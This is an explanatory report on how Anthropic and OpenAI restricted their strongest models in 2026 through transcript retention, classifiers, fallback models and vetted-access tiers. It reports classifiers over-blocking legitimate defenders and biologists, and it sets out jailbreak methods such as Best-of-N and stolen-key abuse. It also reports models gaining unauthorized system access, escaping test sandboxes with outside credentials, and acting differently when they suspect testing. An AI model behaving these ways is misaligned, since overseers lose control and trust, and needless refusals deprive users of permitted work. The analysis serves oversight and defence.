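# Restricting the most capable AI models from high-risk uses, including work whose transcripts cannot be stored

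## Restricting a model by user, task and setting

AI developers keep their strongest models out of some kinds of work, chiefly hacking and biology, because a capable model can do serious damage there. In 2026 the large developer Anthropic also began refusing its strongest models to customers who would not let it keep transcripts. A transcript records what a user or program sent to a model and what the model produced, including its tool calls (commands to other software). Many firms may not let a supplier keep such records.

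Suppose that in June 2026 a large bank's engineers want to use Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, on the bank's own code. The bank's contracts forbid suppliers to keep that code, but Anthropic will not serve Fable 5 unless it can store the transcripts, including the code, for 30 days. Either the bank would have to rewrite its contracts, or Anthropic would have to run the model without the records it relies on to catch attackers.

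This bank is a composite, but real firms described the same obstacles. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), regulated companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models, because adding Anthropic as another holder of their data meant notifying their own customers, reworking contracts and satisfying internal storage rules. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that many firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Both accounts draw on large buyers that Anthropic chose to consult, so they are evidence that firms had this objection, but not of how common it was.

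The deadlock lasted until September 1, when Anthropic promised eligible customers a temporary exemption. In November, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company was starting to let business customers keep the transcripts in their own cloud accounts.

### Four kinds of restriction

The bluntest way to restrict a model is to withhold it from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, under a program called Project Glasswing. The company had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A public version followed less than three months later, so withholding a model can be temporary.

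A developer can instead restrict by user, letting only people it has vetted use a model or do a kind of work that is otherwise blocked. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at its launch in June only Glasswing partners could use it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, security professionals and life scientists can also apply to verification programs that loosen the safeguards on certain products. Such permission is generally called trusted access, and OpenAI grants it for cybersecurity work.

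Restriction by task closes a subject to everyone without special permission. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers) as restricted areas. When a request falls into one of these areas, the user gets a notice and an older, less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involve any fallback, but that is an average across all users, and most of a biologist's professional questions will go to the weaker model.

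A developer can also restrict a model by setting, depending on whether it can monitor the work. Data retention means keeping transcripts for a set period after the model has answered. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep a customer's transcripts after processing, apart from narrow exceptions, most of them legal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the rule that blocked the bank. A covered model is one that Anthropic considers a substantial step up in capability, with elevated risk if someone misuses it. By default, ZDR is not available for these models wherever customers can reach them, including on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. The rule applies even to a bank with an impeccable record and a harmless question.

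Developers combine these restrictions. A security firm that has passed Anthropic's vetting for Mythos 5 must still accept transcript retention, and a Fable 5 customer who accepts retention still cannot use the model on blocked subjects.

### Misuse and misalignment

These restrictions are meant to guard against misuse, where a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, and misalignment, where the model acts against the intentions of its developer or user without anyone asking it to.

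The argument that misuse grows with capability depends on uplift, Anthropic's term for help toward serious harm that an attacker could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Weak models offer little uplift. Mythos-class models can find and exploit software flaws and carry out other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network. In biology, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to carry gene therapies. The Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic acknowledges that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this context, so the result is still some way from the ability to make a weapon. But the skill is dual use, since it could help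 either a gene therapist or someone designing a dangerous virus.

Actual cases fit this argument less well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In nearly all of them, the attackers used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only exception was a distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Attackers could still commit serious crimes with the weaker models. In one intrusion, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens across more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

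Anthropic points to the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which it says greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain the absence of cases, but Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period, only vetted users had Mythos, and the report includes only cases that Anthropic detected. That absence is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion about the strongest models.

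The risk from misalignment grows with capability for a different reason. A chatbot that ignores an instruction produces a bad answer, but an agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by itself with access to real systems, can do lasting damage before anyone checks its work. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can work unattended for longer than any earlier Claude model, which creates more opportunity for such failures.

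Anthropic's tests found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to that of the weaker Opus 4.8. The concern is therefore mostly about how much a misbehaving model could now do. Anthropic became somewhat less confident over the summer. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and in August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

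### Where a weaker model may go

A restriction based on capability need not apply to less capable models. Customers with ZDR could use earlier Claude models on their existing terms throughout the dispute. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic also decided not to impose the retention rule on its newest Opus model. The bank could therefore let an Opus model work on code that it could not show to Fable 5. How much quality it lost by doing so depended on the job; Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead widens as tasks get longer and more complex.

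The same logic explains why Opus 4.8 may answer a suspicious request that Fable 5 may not. Anthropic reasons that the weaker model's answer is far more useful to an honest user than a refusal and, on the uplift argument, helps a dishonest user less than Fable 5's would. This is a judgment about added risk, and given which models turned up in the misuse cases, it does not mean the weaker model is safe.

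### Checking requests and reviewing transcripts

A developer can check for harmful use when a request arrives or later, across many requests. The check on arrival uses a classifier, an automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls into a harmful category. In Fable 5, the classifiers are AI systems separate from the main model, and if one flags a request, the fallback model responds instead. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a variant in Claude Opus 5, in which a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) on every request and passes on whatever it flags for further checking. Neither design requires the developer to store anything after sending the answer.

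Review afterwards uses stored transcripts, mainly for cross-request detection, which means finding misuse by analyzing many requests together, across sessions or accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of passing the classifier, the chance that at least one of 300 passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that checks each message separately would block about 297 of them and treat the other three as harmless.

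Theft of a customer's access key is even harder to detect. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Because the key is valid, the thief's requests look like the customer's own, and only a change in the pattern of requests over time reveals the theft.

OpenAI accepts this part of the argument, even though it continued to offer ZDR for its frontier models when Anthropic did not. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its existing safety checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction separately, and that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. The two companies were competing for the same regulated customers with opposite policies, so their agreement on this technical point is some evidence that it is correct.

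ZDR leaves the check on arrival in place. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results for ZDR customers, and its terms allow it to store the text itself where needed to combat misuse. An attacker who sent 300 variations from one account would presumably still produce many flags. But the developer loses the routine store of text, so it cannot go back to the attempt that succeeded or connect innocent-looking requests from a dozen accounts after the fact. Honest users lose something too, because Anthropic wants the stored text partly to find out where its classifiers raise false alarms.

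### Transcripts, audit logs and records required by law

People on both sides of this dispute do not always mean the same thing by "logs". Wells Fargo meant transcripts when it praised an arrangement in which "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment". OpenAI's "abuse monitoring logs" can also contain the customer's prompts and the model's responses.

An audit log records who accessed or did what and when, and it need not include any of the transcript. Each time an Anthropic reviewer opens a customer's retained conversation, the system makes an entry in a tamper-proof log that the reviewer cannot suppress or change. Eligible customers can get audit logs of access to their data. Such a log helps a bank hold its supplier to account, but it would be of little use for cross-request detection, which needs the content.

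A record required by law is one that a statute or regulator obliges someone to keep. The law determines who must keep it and what it must contain, which may be only an audit log or the full text. Legal duties also explain some exceptions to ZDR. For example, OpenAI must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it retains images flagged as such for manual review, even for ZDR customers.

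ZDR binds only the developer. A bank that has it can still store every transcript on its own machines. The bank in June could not accept a copy held by someone else. Some customers want long records for compliance, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance service that stores transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years by default, though it excludes sessions under ZDR.

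### The earlier default

A 30-day period was already familiar when Anthropic announced its rule. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives deletion within 30 days as the standard for business customers who use its models through the API, the interface for other software. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Both companies make exceptions for legal requirements and for investigating or preventing harm.

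Approved business customers could get an exemption from this default. OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) and a related control, Modified Abuse Monitoring, and customers need its prior approval for either. In 2024 Anthropic granted ZDR to some enterprise customers, only for its API, and later extended it to its coding tool, Claude Code.

The June 2026 rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic was already keeping their transcripts for a time. The rule withdrew the exemption from retention, and only for the company's strongest models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that it overrode zero-retention agreements customers already had. It affected only the organizations that had negotiated such agreements, many of which had done so because they could not otherwise have used the models for sensitive work.

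## One model released as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Fable 5, the model the bank wanted in June, belongs to the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public two months earlier. Project Glasswing was meant to help its partners protect their software against AI cyberattacks. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* names Apple and Nvidia as partners, and Forrester put the total at roughly 50 in April and 150 in June.

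Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) describes heavy use of Mythos Preview inside the company for coding and generating data, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Keeping the model from the public therefore limited misuse by customers, but did much less to reduce the risk that it would misbehave inside Anthropic. The company rated that risk as very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

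### The evidence behind the decision

In the same report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview significantly more capable than its earlier models, particularly at software engineering and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an outside test on a range, a practice network built for simulated attacks, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April, 3 of 10 attempts completed the attack, and in May, 6 of 10 did.

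The May result came too late to influence the April decision, and the improvement could be luck, since each round had only ten attempts. Success on a practice range also does not prove that a model could successfully attack a company whose security staff are watching for intruders. But three complete runs were already enough to show that the model could sometimes carry an attack through all its stages.

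By June, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) placed it far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public report on how it tested them. Anthropic released the model because it thought its safeguards had improved. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. Forrester also offers a commercial explanation, compatible with the first, that a company close to a stock market listing was never going to leave its most capable model unsold.

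Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model falls short of a higher threshold, at which it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could still significantly help a well-resourced attacker.

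On June 9 Anthropic released the model in two forms, Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for everyone. According to the system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. Security researchers using Fable 5 may therefore often get about the same performance as they would from the older Opus 4.8.

### What happens to a blocked request

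Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline some dangerous requests by itself. The classifiers work alongside that training.

Deciding which requests to block is difficult. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to look for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because attackers and defenders both do it. At launch the classifiers blocked both kinds, as well as a band of requests that Anthropic considered probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. If the margin is wide, someone who tricks the classifiers into letting slightly more through will usually gain only something harmless.

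Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some of the wrongly blocked requests were classifier mistakes, but many resulted from this deliberate choice, which the company had expected to frustrate users.

The margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a question about isolating such a toxin has little basis for judging whether the work is dangerous, and Anthropic believes that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

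In addition to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the classifiers cover the development of frontier AI models, including the systems used to train them and the design of specialized chips. The launch post did not list frontier AI development. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could speed up rival developers who lacked comparable safeguards.

For Fable 5's first two days, Anthropic handled this subject differently from the others. It planned to weaken the model's answers without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage from the system card on June 10 and believed that Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind. On June 11 Anthropic revised the card and replaced the hidden weakening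 with a fallback to an Opus model. This was an improvement for honest users. An engineer who knows that another model answered can look for help elsewhere, and is less likely to abandon a good idea because of a deliberately poor answer.

The response to a blocked request depends on how the user reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to an Opus model, and a notice names the model that answered. The API by default returns a refusal with a reason and a category, such as cybersecurity. Developers can send the request to another model themselves or switch on an automatic fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and customers cannot turn it off, but the system records an event each time it happens.

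### How well the blocks hold

When nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tests. In a more informative test, an automated attacker did try to evade them. It had 400 turns to get a short offensive task done, and it could restart or rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. SC Media reports that it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen an attack succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

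When the classifiers catch an attacker, the attacker gets the fallback model, Opus 4.8, whose own safeguards failed in more than half of these tests. The protection then comes mainly from Opus 4.8's lower capability.

Outside testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior. A public bounty program found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial session, which is a reason not to read too much into the bounty result. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, which is part of its case for keeping transcripts from these models for 30 days.

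### The June suspension

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the order came from the Department of Commerce and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

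The order followed a report that Fable's block on cybersecurity work had failed. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had bypassed the classifier only for borderline defensive work, which Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

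The government's side is harder to establish. According to a timeline that Agentpedia compiled from press reports, the stated reason for the order was a jailbreak that could turn the models into unrestricted cyber tools. Agentpedia also reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw, while Anthropic disputed its severity. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center later examined the old and new safeguards and found both very strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's technical staff did not share the alarm that had led to the order.

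The suspension is relevant to restricted use, although the order sorted people by nationality rather than by what they wanted to do. It began because officials doubted that a restriction by task was working, and it ended after Anthropic tightened that restriction with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, its customers face more false alarms so that the classifier can block help that an attacker could get from Haiku.

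On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organizations. The public regained Fable 5 five days later. Mythos 5 probably came back first because the government and Anthropic knew who its users were.

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to judge jailbreaks. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct. A common scale would make sudden suspensions less likely, but governments have good reason to want a say in it, because the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores.

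### A defender's request, from June to November

Suppose a small company maintains a program for opening medical images. One of its engineers suspects that a malformed file could make the program run an attacker's code. She wants to find the flaw, learn whether anyone could exploit it, and fix it.

In June she asks Fable 5 to search the source code for the flaw. The request is defensive, but the classifier cannot verify that she works for the company, and looking for vulnerabilities falls into the ambiguous category. She gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. If she runs the search every night through the API, she gets a refusal unless the company has set up a fallback.

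At the start of September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is allowed to search for vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. The engineer now gets her answer from Fable. But she still has to decide whether to send hospitals an emergency update or wait for the next scheduled release, and a working exploit would show her how urgent the problem is. When she asks for one, Fable hands the request to Opus. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists two other kinds of work that Fable still redirects: penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, and searching for vulnerabilities in compiled software. So if the flaw is in a component that a supplier delivers without source code, the weaker model, Opus, does the search. Fixing the flaw is ordinary programming, so Fable should do it, although the safety margin may sometimes interfere.

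A Glasswing partner with the same problem could take all of these steps with Mythos 5. The small company must apply and pass Anthropic's vetting to get that access. Even with approval, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 when it first came out.

The company can also use Claude Security, a product that scans a codebase for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. It has run on Mythos since September. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can now use Mythos 5.2 through the product without joining the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's scheme for vetting security professionals. They can use the stronger model to find flaws, but only for a task that Anthropic has defined in advance.

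### Narrower blocks and a stronger model

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed vulnerability searches, and part came from more precise classifiers. The company kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic acknowledged in the Fable 5.1 system card that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

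Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic designated both as covered models on November 9. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Together, the 60% reduction and the earlier cybersecurity reduction would leave roughly a sixth of the blocks that users met before September, though Anthropic measured the two on different sets of products. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. These percentages don't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

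Fable's safeguards modestly reduce performance on a broad mix of coding tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Fable ran with its safeguards on, and Opus models completed the tasks where those safeguards intervened. People whose whole job is penetration testing lose far more performance than these scores suggest.

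In biology, the largest change came on August 7, when Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Scientists who need more access must apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

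Mythos kept improving at the work that is restricted in Fable. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. The difference is about 150 vulnerabilities, which matters to anyone defending a large system. But Opus also scored high, so an attacker without Mythos could still get most of this skill by getting around the safeguards on Opus. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures on the Firefox browser. His statement is a customer's endorsement in a product launch, though Mozilla had worked with successive Claude models all year and could compare it with them.

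Anthropic had also become more concerned about models breaking out of their test environments, as three had done in the incidents it reported in July. It tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment) on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, both 5.2 models were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested, so some of the improvement could disappear in real work.

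Anthropic used training as well as a classifier to restrict the 5.2 models' use in frontier AI development. During training, it limited their gains in skills such as improving the design of language models, and Anthropic says their performance on these skills is about level with Opus 5.5's. This restriction also applies to Mythos customers, because approved users cannot recover an ability that the model never acquired.

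### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

Security professionals complained about the blocks as soon as Fable 5 came out. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the model had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. People do this work to catch intruders or clean up after them. Lee is one tester, but a wide safety margin would be expected to produce results like his.

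The complaint is persuasive because attackers can get around a block more easily than honest users can. An attacker can rephrase a request hundreds of times or move to another company's model. A defender needs an answer quickly during an incident, and her employer may forbid unapproved tools. Forrester predicted that the first document that security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a guide to getting around its fallbacks. It also objected that companies now depend on a safeguard whose scope and sensitivity Anthropic sets alone, without real public governance.

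Anthropic replies that it could not have released Fable 5 without broad blocks. It says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about a restricted subject. Anthropic also gave defenders Mythos before the public got Fable, and has narrowed the blocks with each release since August.

Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report help settle part of this. If Opus 4.8 can find a flaw, blocking the search on Fable 5 barely hinders an attacker. It also barely hinders a defender, because Opus 4.8 answers her instead. The block matters most for problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve, where it holds back both attackers and unvetted defenders, while vetted defenders keep the advantage.

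Defenders as a group probably gained from the arrangement, but the gains went to those Anthropic had approved. In June, these were about 150 organizations. Forrester warned of a widening divide between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity, since Mythos required both approval and a large budget. The complaint was strongest between June and September, when an ordinary company could not use Fable 5 even to look for flaws in its own source code. By November, it applied mainly to penetration testers, people who examine compiled software, and others who need working exploits but have not passed Anthropic's vetting.

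## OpenAI's reviewed access for cybersecurity work

OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026, four months before Anthropic released Fable 5. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a defender or an attacker, an ambiguity that is also a problem for Fable's classifiers. OpenAI therefore decided to consider who was making a request as well as its content.

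### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

The program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. High, the level below Critical, requires extra safeguards. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026), but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

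OpenAI's early checks worked much like Fable's later fallback. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. The checks mostly applied to accounts rather than single requests, so a developer who triggered them could lose the stronger model until joining Trusted Access. Willison (2026) noted that individuals joined by sending a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Businesses could apply for a whole team.

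By April OpenAI was also training models to refuse less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can, among other things, examine compiled software without the source code. Anthropic still redirects that work from Fable. OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among the participants.

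GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI said it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system either flags the chat or offers a harmless substitute, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, the same GPT-5.5 writes a working demonstration. If the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a local test server.

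In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers named after Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to find and exploit flaws.

Removing GPT-5.6 Sol's filters made little difference to how often it completed the most dangerous requests, such as those for exploit chains and ways around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI had trained Sol itself to refuse most of these requests, so it still refused them without the outside filters. The test was OpenAI's own and measured the models' willingness to answer, which is weak evidence of the quality of their answers.

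GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model, did worse than Sol when OpenAI asked the models to find flaws in a codebase and report on them, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. A vetted team whose requests Sol already accepts may have little reason to switch to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had become its first Critical model for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop its own attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

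Part of OpenAI's evidence came from two supervised trials, which Gooding describes in detail in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Human experts watched for safety problems and confirmed the findings, but could not suggest ideas. In the first trial, Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that ran code outside a web browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the second trial, Astra produced a working exploit against the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours.

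Outside testers at first confirmed only part of the jump in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security lab Irregular, reported that the success rate on the lab's easiest real-world challenges had risen from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. So in September, the claim about well-protected systems depended largely on OpenAI's own trials.

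The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided stronger outside evidence in December. It had built a practice network called Zero Energy, with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The models were told only to take control of the Windows systems in the network's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168.

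The test was easier than AISI had intended because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without a login. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives other reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, an important Windows protection was not running, and no security staff were watching. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network might be better defended than many real ones. The result supports the Critical rating for what Astra can do once it has reached a network. It is weaker evidence that Astra could break in from outside or evade an alert security team.

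OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, with an extra security review for anyone who wants more access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If the Critical rating is right, a publicly available model has that level of ability, and OpenAI depends on refusals, monitoring and vetting to keep attackers from using it.

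### The tiers at the end of November

At launch, Astra reviewed code and wrote patches but refused to produce even a demonstration exploit. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had planned to allow advanced cyber work for a group of testers first and then extend it through Daybreak Blue, but by late November it had mostly reserved that work for Red. OpenAI's current help page describes the arrangement as follows.

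| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
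| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Anyone with standard access can use the general models to review code, plan defenses and write patches. The Blue tier is for defensive work that looks more suspicious, such as analyzing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch stops an attack. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for it. The Red tier covers penetration testing and research into exploits. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but Red now accepts only businesses and other organizations, with a few exceptions.

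The engineer with the suspect medical-image program could use OpenAI's standard tier to read her source code and draft a fix. With Blue, she could use GPT-6 Sol to help judge how serious the flaw is and test the patch. But if she wants Astra to build an exploit so she can show hospitals why they should update tonight, her company needs Red. If she maintained the program alone as a volunteer, she could not apply for Red.

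After a company is approved, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and a user in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, must then switch it on for the request. Joining therefore doesn't automatically give every employee a less restricted model.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, has the tightest conditions. OpenAI trained this version of Astra for vulnerability research and rates it Critical too. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that by default it accepts API requests only from approved networks. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, it scored 48.5%, against 42.4% for the ordinary Astra, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The gap is modest, so for many Red customers,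 permission to use Astra's existing skills may be worth more than the extra training.

OpenAI forbids users in every tier from breaking into systems without permission, and customers may not resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders. OpenAI also keeps some technical blocks. In May it said that it would still refuse trusted users' requests to steal credentials, hide inside a system or deploy malware.

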